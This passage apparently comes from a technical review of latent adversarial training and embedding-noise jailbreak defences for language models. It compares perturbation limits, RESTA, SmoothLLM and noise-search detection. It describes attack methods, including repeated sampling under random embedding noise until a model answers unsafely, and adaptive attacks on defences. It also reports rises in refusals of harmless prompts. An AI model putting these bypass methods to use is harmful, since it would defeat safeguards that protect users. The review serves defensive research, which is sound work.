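| Input embeddings in four open models | 0.8 to 1.6 | Any direction |
| LLaMA-1B | 13 | 27° |
| Pythia-410M, middle layers | 15 to 25 | 24° to 14° |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 137 | 2.5° |
| Qwen-1.7B | 567 | 0.6° |
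| Gemma-1B | 6,420 | 0.05° |

The table doesn't include any of the four models that Assogba and colleagues trained, so we can't use it to place those models exactly. A very long first-token vector can also inflate an average norm, in which case the perturbation would turn ordinary tokens' vectors further than the table suggests.

The gap between the embeddings and the deeper layers is larger than these uncertainties. Two embeddings of norm 1.6 are at most 3.2 apart, so a limit of 6 hardly restricts the embedding adversary. It could replace each token with any other, and so turn the prompt into any other prompt of the same length.

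The largest angle by which a perturbation can turn a vector also shrinks with depth. If a model's norms grew as fast as those of GPT-2 XL, a vector of norm 10 at layer 8 would have a norm of about 20 at layer 24, and the largest turn would fall from 37 to 17 degrees. However, perturbations from earlier layers carry over into later ones. If all four perturbations pointed the same way and the sublayers between them neither enlarged nor corrected them, they would add up to a displacement of 24 by layer 24.

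These figures assume that the limit applies to each token's vector separately, which the published formula doesn't specify. If the limit applies to all tokens together and the adversary spreads the perturbation evenly over 100 of them, each token's vector moves by only 0.6.

The adversary may not have reached the limit. Starting from zero, it could move a distance of 6 in 16 steps with a step size of 0.001 only if the gradient had an average length of at least 375. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales gradients, would typically move each entry by about 0.001 per step, so a vector with 4,096 entries would move by about 1 over the 16 steps. Papers on LAT should therefore report the length the perturbations reached as well as the limit.

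The same settings had very different effects on the four models. In the next table, safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness score over twelve jailbreak attacks. IFEval tests whether a model follows simple, checkable instructions, and fluency is a judge's rating of answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Safety | IFEval | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
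| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 100.0 → 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 99.8 → 100.0 |

Llama became almost completely safe but nearly useless at following instructions, while Qwen's safety improved less and it still followed instructions almost as well as before. Vector length could explain this difference, since Llama models tend to have short vectors and Qwen models much longer ones. A limit of 6 would then let perturbations change the direction of vectors a lot in Llama's middle layers and very little in Qwen's. Gemma doesn't fit this explanation. Training changed the 9B Gemma 2 model drastically, yet the perturbations in its middle layers were negligible if its vectors are anywhere near as long as Gemma-1B's. Much of the change may have come from the perturbed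 embeddings or from the fine-tuning itself. Repeating the training with E set to zero in selected layers would separate these causes.

### Perturbing only the embeddings

Tokens are discrete, so an adversary can't take a gradient step from one word towards another, but it can take one from a word's embedding, which is a continuous vector. Continuous adversarial training perturbs embeddings in this way to avoid the slow search for attack strings that R2D2 requires. Xhonneux and colleagues developed a targeted version in 2024, which Sheshadri and colleagues used as a baseline. In Llama-2-7B-chat, refusal training with embedding perturbations cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 16.8 to 1.9 per cent and that of prefilling attacks from 27.7 to 4.3 per cent. Adding perturbations in deeper layers made the model more robust on average, so the embedding perturbations account for much of the gain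 but not all.

The limit on the size of a perturbation to an embedding could be a fraction r of that embedding's norm. The perturbation could then rotate any token's embedding by at most arcsin r, or about 6 degrees at r = 0.1. A single absolute limit instead allows short embeddings to rotate further than long ones.

### Perturbations matched to the activation

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, avoid choosing a length. They rescale a random vector δ so that its entries have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as those of the activation h:

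δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ))/σ(δ)

They describe the resulting changes as small, but the formula gives them the same length as the activation itself. The mean of a vector's squared entries is μ² + σ², so two vectors with the same number of entries, the same mean and the same standard deviation have the same norm:

‖δ′‖² = d(μ² + σ²) = ‖h‖²

If the mean entry is close to zero, a random δ′ is nearly perpendicular to h. Adding it to h turns h by about 45 degrees and makes it 1.41 times as long. The perturbation has the same relative strength as Korznikov and colleagues' random steering at c = 1.

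Gu and colleagues attacked models by adding such a vector at one layer while the model generated each token of its answer. At the most vulnerable layer, the attack obtained harmful answers to 45 of 100 requests in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 41 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These numbers rise to 89 and 96 if success at any layer counts, but that gives the attack about thirty chances per request. The added vector's relative size was the same at every layer, so the model's longer vectors in later layers can't explain why some layers were more vulnerable.

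Their defence, layer-wise adversarial patch training, fine-tunes the model to give its original safe answer under these perturbations. They then average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones to preserve the model's abilities. On held-out attack cases, the average success rate at the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours fell from 29 to 9 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35 to 28 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, fell by 4 points in Qwen and 3 in Llama. Despite its name, the method trains on random perturbations, so it is closer to the random baseline of Casper and colleagues than to LAT.

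### Replacing the norm ball

Limiting a perturbation's length is only a convenient proxy for requiring that the perturbed vector still represent roughly the same request. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) reverses the usual constraint by making the perturbation δ as long as possible while keeping the change in the model's loss below a threshold. Its aim is to make models respond consistently to different wordings of a question, not to stop jailbreaks. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the paraphrases that produced the worst answers tended to lie further from the original question in the middle of the network, with a modest correlation (0.36). After training against long perturbations, a judge preferred the model's worst answers 0.5 to 4 percentage points more often.

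In pre-norm models, an adversary that maximises the Euclidean length of δ can often make δ long simply by lengthening h without changing its direction, because normalisation removes this change before the next sublayer. Vardhan and Teja's results in Pythia suggest that modest changes of this kind raise the loss very little. The adversary might therefore make δ longer without finding anything like a new wording. Maximising the angle between h and h + δ instead would prevent this.

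Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, use no limit on length at all. They regard norm balls as an unjustified assumption about the geometry of a model's vectors. In the adversarial version of their method, AdLIRA, the first third of the network's layers acts as the adversary. Training alternates between two phases:

- In the attack phase, only the first third of the layers learns. It looks for new ways of representing a harmful instruction that lead to a harmful answer.
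- In the aligning phase, only the middle third learns. It maps these representations to ones that lead to a safe answer.

In both phases, a penalty replaces the norm limit and keeps the model's predictions on benign instructions close to the original ones. The attacking layers can turn a harmful instruction's vector by any angle, as long as the same weights still process benign instructions properly. The method also blocks gradients that come directly from answer positions, so that training changes how the model represents the instruction.

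The researchers tested AdLIRA against PEZ, which optimises a string of tokens, and against an attack that optimises the embeddings directly.

| Model | Training | ASR, embedding attack | ASR, PEZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Released model | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| | Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| | AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Released model | 93.8% | – |
| | Circuit breakers | 65.6% | – |
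| | AdLIRA | 28.1% | – |

Circuit breakers, an earlier defence, turn the vectors for harmful content away from their original directions. With AdLIRA, the models refused none of the benign test requests, and MMLU scores changed by −0.2 points in Gemma and +2.2 in Llama. The comparison doesn't include norm-limited LAT, and Easley and Farquhar attribute most of the improvement to the blocked gradients. The results therefore show that LAT can work without a norm limit, but not that removing the limit caused the improvement.

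### Many directions at one length

*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different weakness in LAT. An adversary that aims for a fixed harmful answer produces similar failures, whereas real jailbreaks use role-play, code and other languages. The paper's method needs no target answer. It learns 64 directions v₁, …, v₆₄, each of length one. For each direction v, it adds λ·v to every token's vector at layer 10 and averages the resulting change at layer 20 over several harmful prompts. The directions are trained to maximize the nuclear norm of the matrix of these average changes. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so it is large when the changes are long and point in many different directions.

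The table gives the average harmfulness score (out of 100) across the paper's seven attacks, the share of harmless but sensitive prompts that the model refused, and the average accuracy on three academic benchmarks. ReFAT is the earlier defence that ablates a refusal direction during training.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Harmless prompts refused | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
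| | Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| | ReFAT | 8.9 | 16.7% | 74.0% |
| | Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| | Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| | ReFAT | 7.2 | 29.9% | 61.5% |
| | Target-free LAT | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
| | Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| | ReFAT | 12.1 | 3.6% | 56.4% |
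| | Target-free LAT | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

Every method made the models refuse more harmless prompts, and targeted LAT increased these refusals the most. The target-free method's advantage was especially large against an attack that disguises requests as code, where it scored 6 to 9 and the other methods scored 18 to 23.

The length λ is fixed, so the adversary can change only the direction of the perturbation. In a ten-step example, 17 per cent of the answers were harmful with random starting directions and about 70 per cent after a few steps of optimisation. The perturbations had the same length in both cases, so length doesn't determine how harmful a perturbation is. In another experiment, which varied only the set of directions, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions made Qwen as robust as training on all 512, and both did better than training on a single targeted direction.

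The perturbation's length still needs careful tuning. Chen and colleagues used λ = 1.5 for Llama and Mistral but 15 for Qwen. If vectors at layer 10 are about ten times as long in Qwen as in the other two models, both settings rotate them by roughly the same angle. In Qwen, raising λ from 5 to 15 made the adversary more effective and the trained model safer. Above 15, the adversary obtained fewer harmful answers, and the trained model refused more harmless prompts. A researcher who used Llama's setting for Qwen would probably have concluded that the method hardly works on Qwen.

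### What a fixed limit might teach the model

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that LAT removes the parts of a network that produce harmful behaviour. They consider that their results support this but do not confirm it, and they left the mechanism to later work. The geometry suggests two other ways a model could withstand a norm-limited adversary.

If the length of the perturbation is capped at a fixed E, a model could lower its training loss by making its vectors longer, without learning anything about harmful requests. Multiplying the embedding and every write to the residual stream by the same number a > 1 leaves the output of a pre-norm model unchanged, but reduces the largest angle by which the adversary can turn a vector h to arcsin(E/(a‖h‖)). With E = 6 and a norm of 10, making every vector six times as long would cut this angle from 37 to 5.7 degrees. Short fine-tuning runs probably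 can't change the norms this much, but comparing the norms before and after training would be an easy check. A limit proportional to the norm removes the incentive to lengthen the vectors.

The model could also increase the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. If the average harmful and harmless vectors are 4 apart, an adversary with a limit of 6 can move a typical harmful vector all the way to the harmless average. If training widens the gap to 12, the same adversary can cover only half of it. But a wider gap would not protect against directional ablation, which removes the whole component along that direction, however long it is. Widening the gap might even concentrate refusal in one direction, making refusal easier to remove. Spreading refusal over several directions would protect better against both limited perturbations and ablation. Measuring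 the stable rank and the normalised gap before and after LAT, and then ablating the strongest direction, would show which of these changes occurred.

### An experiment to compare angular and length limits

A comparison of norm-ball and angular limits would need three adversaries. The first can add any perturbation δ with a norm of at most E. The second has a limit of ‖h‖ sin φ for each token, so it can turn each vector h by at most φ. The third can also turn each vector by up to φ but must keep the vector's norm unchanged. Its projection step rescales h + δ to the norm of h. If the angle between h and h + δ is larger than φ, the step instead turns h by exactly φ towards h + δ, using Vardhan and Teja's rotation formula.

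The two angular adversaries differ only in whether they can change the norm, so comparing the models trained against them would show whether that ability matters. Comparing the fixed limit with the proportional one would show the effect of treating tokens and layers evenly. None of the three adversaries should perturb the first token, because a proportional limit would let the adversary disrupt the attention sink, which a fixed limit barely affects.

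Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would be good test models because they seem to need perturbations of such different lengths. Researchers would train each model at several values of E and φ, then measure jailbreak success, refusals of harmless prompts and instruction following. If the same φ gave the best trade-off in both models while the best E differed tenfold, developers could reuse one model's angular limit in another without a new search.

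## Adding noise to embeddings as a jailbreak defence

Latent adversarial training changes a model's weights so that it keeps refusing when an adversary disturbs its vectors. Noise-based defences instead add random noise to the vectors while the model answers, without changing the weights. They rely on noise disrupting jailbreak prompts more easily than ordinary ones. But random noise can also weaken refusal, so the outcome depends on the kind of prompt, the size of the noise and how the defender combines the answers from the noisy runs.

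### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing began as a defence for image classifiers. The defender adds random noise to several copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the majority answer. An attacker's carefully tuned change to the input then has to fool the classifier on most of the noisy copies.

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, applies this to text. As *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes it, SmoothLLM changes random characters in each copy of the prompt, generates an answer to each copy and uses a jailbreak classifier to take the vote. The defence exploits a weakness of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to a request. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), some ways of perturbing 10 per cent of the string's characters cut the attack's success rate below 1 per cent.

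A majority vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only when the noise breaks the attack in most copies. If each of ten noisy copies independently leads to a refusal with probability 0.7, at least six will lead to refusals 85 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.3, this happens only 5 per cent of the time.

For continuous inputs, Gaussian noise also provides a guarantee. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends it to models that read images and text, by sorting their answers into harmful and harmless. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and a noisy copy gives a harmless answer with probability p, the majority answer stays harmless for any change to the input shorter than

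R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that moving the input by a distance r can lower p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half while r is below R.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) objects that Gaussian noise doesn't apply to text, which is discrete. A defender could add the noise to token embeddings, which are continuous, but the guarantee would cover only small changes. With σ = 0.04 and p = 0.99, it covers changes up to a distance R of about 0.09. Two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are 1.41 apart, so replacing a single token with another can move the prompt about fifteen times that distance. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that a certain number of character changes destroys the attack, which may not be true of attacks written in ordinary language.

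### How RESTA works

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, moved the noise from characters to embeddings. Their defence, RESTA, makes no claim to a guarantee. It works as follows:

1. Make ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and add fresh noise to the user's tokens in each. The system prompt and chat template stay clean.
2. Let the model choose the most likely next token for each copy.
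3. Take the token with the most votes and append its clean embedding to every copy.
4. After 20 output tokens, drop the copies and continue from the original prompt and those 20 tokens.

The method needs no classifier or second model. It adds noise only for the start of the answer, because a model that begins with a refusal usually continues to refuse. This keeps the extra computation small. It also limits the damage to ordinary use, since the model writes most of a long answer from the prompt without noise.

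Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2, on attack prompts from JailbreakBench. Besides GCG and PAIR, the attacks included a random-search attack, which combines a hand-written template with a string that it improves by trial and error. In the table, AlpacaEval is the share of answers that a judge model chose over stored Vicuna answers, and IFEval again tests instruction following. The character version keeps RESTA's voting and 20-token limit but perturbs characters instead of embeddings.

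| Model and attack | Defence | ASR | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | None | 94% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| | SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| | Character version | 44% | 47.5% | 31.4% |
| | RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | None | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| | SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| | RESTA, σ = 0.4 | 50.0% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
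| | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| Vicuna, random search | None | 96% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| | RESTA | 44% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Llama 2, random search | None | 69% | 51.0% | 38.3% |
| | Character version | 0% | 50.5% | 34.2% |
| | RESTA | 0% | 48.9% | 36.8% |

The character version is the fairest comparison, because SmoothLLM perturbs the prompt for the whole answer and so loses more utility. Against GCG on Vicuna, embedding noise beat character noise on attack success and AlpacaEval and matched it on IFEval. But GCG is the easiest of these attacks to stop. A filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity caught every GCG prompt and rejected fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary ones, though it did little against PAIR and random search. PAIR writes fluent prompts, and RESTA let 30 per cent of them through even at its stronger setting.

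AlpacaEval also understates how much the noise degrades the model. At σ = 0.8, the AlpacaEval score fell by only 3.8 points, while the IFEval score fell by a third. Hase and colleagues chose the type and strength of noise separately for each attack, but a developer has to choose one setting before knowing which attack will come.

### What the four kinds of noise do to an embedding

Hase and colleagues suspected that an embedding's direction carries its meaning and that noise along that direction would therefore do less harm. They tested four kinds of noise. Let e be an embedding, ê its direction, and z a vector of independent normal values with standard deviation σ:

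- All directions: e + z.
- Orthogonal: e + z, after removing the part of z that lies along ê.
- Hard directional: e + z₁ê, where z₁ is a single random number.
- Soft directional: e + z ⊙ ê, which multiplies each entry of ê by its own random number.

The symbol σ means something different in each formula, so the very different ranges of σ needed to bring GCG's success on Vicuna from near its undefended level to zero can't be compared directly. Vicuna-13B has 5,120 entries per embedding, so noise in all directions has a length of about σ√5120, or 71.6σ, whereas hard noise has a typical length of σ. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published settings, not measured.

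| Noise | Range of σ | Typical length | Turn of an embedding of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.7 to 2.9 | 36° to 71° |
| Orthogonal | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.7 to 2.9 | 36° to 71° |
| Soft directional | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 27° to 68° |
| Hard directional | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0° or 180° |

Noise along the embedding is no weaker than noise in all directions when both move the vector the same distance. It stopped GCG at a typical distance of about 1.2, compared with 2.9 for noise in all directions.

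Despite its name, soft directional noise is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, as are the first two kinds of noise. For e = (3, 4), ê is (0.6, 0.8). If the random numbers are 1 and −1, multiplying each entry of ê by its random number gives the noise (0.6, −0.8), which is mostly perpendicular to e. With thousands of entries, the positive and negative contributions along ê cancel almost completely. If the entries of e are roughly normal, the part along ê is typically only about 2 per cent of the noise's length. Removing one direction out of 5,120 from noise in all directions changes it very little, which explains why the orthogonal version needed the same σ.

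Only hard noise moves the vector along its own line, but it doesn't always preserve the direction. When z₁ is below −‖e‖, the embedding reverses. The probability of this is

Φ(−‖e‖/σ)

Hase and colleagues don't report Vicuna's embedding norms. *Stable Language Model Pre-training by Reducing Embedding Variability* (Chung, Hong and colleagues, 2024) only plots the spread of the entries in Llama 2's embeddings, which largely determines the norm. The next table therefore uses the range of median norms from the four open models described earlier and assumes Vicuna's norms are similar.

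| Embedding norm | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 21.2% | 25.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.6% | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.2% |
| 1.6 | below 0.1% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 9.1% |

At a norm of 1 and σ = 1.0, hard noise would reverse the embeddings of about 16 of every 100 user tokens. Vicuna is a pre-norm model, so its first attention sublayer would receive the exact negative of its usual input for each of these tokens and an almost unchanged input for most others.

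About 12 of every 100 token embeddings would shrink to less than a quarter of their length, including about 5 of the 16 reversed ones. When an embedding is this short, the vectors that later layers add to it largely determine its direction, so the noise in effect erases the token.

Hard noise may have worked at shorter distances because it puts its whole length on the one component that identifies the token. Perpendicular noise spreads over thousands of directions. At σ = 0.04, its component along any particular token's direction is typically 0.04, while an embedding of length 1 keeps a component of 1 along its own direction. The original token therefore remains easy to identify even after the embedding has turned by 71 degrees.

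The trade-off between attack success and utility doesn't depend on the scale of σ, and on this measure hard noise did best against PAIR and soft noise did best against random search. These advantages may be real, but preserved direction explains them poorly. A better test would multiply each embedding by exp(s·x), where x is a standard normal number and s sets the strength. This factor is always positive, so it changes only the length. A second test could reverse the direction of 16 per cent of the token embeddings and leave the rest unchanged.

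### Searching for noise that restores refusal

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, use noise to detect jailbreaks rather than to make answers safer. Their method searches for a disturbance that makes the model refuse. If it finds one within a fixed number of attempts, it rejects the prompt. Otherwise the model answers the undisturbed prompt, so ordinary answers lose no quality.

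They first disturbed one embedding coordinate at strengths from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05. Gibberish mostly appeared above a strength of 20, as they had expected of large disturbances. Below that, strengths that caused refusal alternated with strengths that left the answer unaffected, so no single strength works for every prompt. They had instead expected small disturbances to change nothing and moderate ones to cause refusals. Disturbing the last token of the prompt worked best, and changing 20 coordinates worked no better than changing one.

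To shorten the search, Lin and colleagues looked up the vocabulary token nearest to each successfully disturbed embedding. In Llama 2 and Vicuna, three tokens accounted for 90 per cent of the cases. The detector first moves embeddings towards such "anchor" tokens and then tries random strengths. Because Lin and colleagues collected only successful disturbances, the anchors might be the tokens nearest to any strongly disturbed embedding, with no special link to refusal.

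The table gives the share of successful jailbreak prompts that the method detected. I-FSJ fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several jailbreak strategies. The false alarms come from AlpacaEval and IFEval prompts.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Random search | I-FSJ | AutoDAN-Turbo | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 65% | 0 to 1% |
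| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 1 to 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 87% | 98% | 99% | 52% | 0% |

The PAIR figure for Llama 2 matters little, because PAIR never succeeded against the undefended model in the same paper's main comparison. GuardReasoner, a separate guard model, detected at least as many AutoDAN-Turbo attacks (65 to 76 per cent), but it also rejected 24 to 38 per cent of the ordinary prompts.

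The defence rejects a prompt if any attempt produces a refusal, so each extra attempt raises the chance of rejecting a harmless prompt. With 50 independent attempts, keeping that false-alarm rate to 1 per cent means the model can refuse a harmless prompt in only about one attempt in 5,000. AlpacaEval and IFEval consist mostly of requests that no model would refuse. Harmless requests that sound harmful, such as those in XSTest, would be a much harder test.

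Lin and colleagues also ran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo directly against the defended models, so that the attacks could adapt. The table shows these success rates alongside those from the main comparison.

| Model and attack | Noise search, main | Noise search, adaptive | RESTA, main | RESTA, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, PAIR | 0% | 2% | 30% | 36% |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN-Turbo | 26% | 33% | 44% | 48% |
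| Llama 2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 10% | 17% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, PAIR | 4% | 4% | 22% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5, AutoDAN-Turbo | 29% | 30% | 49% | 46% |

The adaptive attacks were probably not very strong. An attacker who knows the defence can fall back on the ordinary attack, so adapting shouldn't lower the success rate, but it did for RESTA in Qwen2.5. Both attacks also rewrite the prompt without using gradients to find one that keeps working under many different disturbances. That gradient search is the most direct way to attack a defence that relies on jailbreak prompts being fragile.

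Noise added deeper in the network had to be much stronger and seldom caused refusal. Lin and colleagues suggest that noise added early has more layers to grow through. Another possible explanation is that hidden vectors are longer in deeper layers. Scaling the noise to the vector's length at each layer would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Noise that weakens safeguards

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) used almost the same operation as an attack in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*. They added independent Gaussian noise to the prompt's embeddings and sampled repeatedly until the model gave an unsafe answer. This worked for every JailbreakBench request in all six open-weight models they tested, and the first success on a new request typically took less than a minute.

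This doesn't contradict RESTA's results. An attacker needs only one unsafe answer, but a majority vote gives one only if most of the samples are unsafe. If 5 per cent of noisy copies lead to an unsafe answer, the chance of getting at least one in 100 independent samples is 99.4 per cent, while the chance that six or more out of ten are unsafe is about three in a million. Voting on complete answers would hide this weakness as long as unsafe answers remained a minority, and adding noise without a vote would expose it. Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on jailbreak prompts and ordinary tasks but not on plain harmful requests, where there is no attack for the noise to disrupt and it can only weaken the refusal.

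In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding noise to the hidden activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They set the noise's standard deviation to α times that of the activations. If the activations' entries average about zero, α = 0.10 means the noise is a tenth as long as the activation vector and turns it by about 6 degrees at each place it is added. The last three columns of the table give the share of harmful requests that succeeded, as judged separately by two classifiers and a simple search for refusal phrases.

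| Change to the model | Perplexity | Benchmark accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Noise, α = 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Noise, α = 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Strongest noise | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |

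General damage to the model explains part of the weaker refusal, since perplexity and accuracy also worsened, but not all of it. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, weakened refusal about as much as noise at α = 0.08 but raised perplexity by only 0.75, compared with 4.0 for the noise. At the strongest noise level, the two classifiers' results differed by almost 40 points, so how dangerous heavy noise appears depends greatly on which classifier is used.

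Liu and colleagues then tried to make refusal more robust by giving the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a few steps that estimate each update from the loss at randomly perturbed weights. These extra steps favour weights that stay safe when changed slightly. At α = 0.10, ordinary training lowered the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 25.7 to 21.1 per cent, and the extra steps lowered it to 19.9. Noise still nearly tripled the rate.

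These activation results agree with those of Gu and colleagues, who used random vectors as long as the activations themselves, and with the random steering experiments. Liu and colleagues used much shorter noise vectors than either of these used, although the total disturbance also depends on how many layers receive the noise.

### What a defender should match and measure

Models differ widely in how much noise they tolerate, so a σ chosen for one is a poor guide for another. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, added noise to the attention and MLP outputs of eight models and found the largest σ at which each still answered simple questions with at least 95 per cent accuracy. It was 0.004 in Mistral-Small-24B, 0.010 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.04 in Qwen3.8-27B, 0.22 in Qwen3-32B and 0.27 in Seed-OSS-36B,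 which is more than 60 times the Mistral value.

Defenders should therefore set the noise relative to each token's own vector. For noise in all directions with a length of r times the norm, this means

σ = r‖e‖/√d

Noise nearly perpendicular to an embedding turns it by about arctan r, where r is the length of the noise divided by the length of the embedding. At r = 0.5 this is about 27 degrees for any model or token. Noise along the embedding only rescales or reverses it, so the distribution of the scaling factor and the share of reversed tokens matter more than the average angle. Tests of different kinds of noise should first match r, then compare attack success at equal utility.

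As with steering, the tests need to include plain harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful, as well as jailbreak prompts and ordinary tasks. Results for single noisy copies would show any errors that the vote hides. Gu and colleagues' probe, which measures how much a disturbance lowers the probability of the model's original answer, could show that a refusal is weakening before the answer changes.

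The noise may also change behaviour in ways that such tests miss. When Fornasiere and colleagues asked models whether a sentence had been perturbed, the models answered yes at most 12.6 per cent of the time without noise, and most answered yes at least 95.9 per cent of the time at the strongest noise level. A model that can detect the noise could behave differently under it, so developers should run their safety tests with the same noise they will deploy.

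Researchers testing the defence with adaptive attacks should optimise each prompt over many draws of the noise and count every retry. If a defence lets an attack through 2 per cent of the time, with fresh noise on each attempt, an attacker who submits the same prompt 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.
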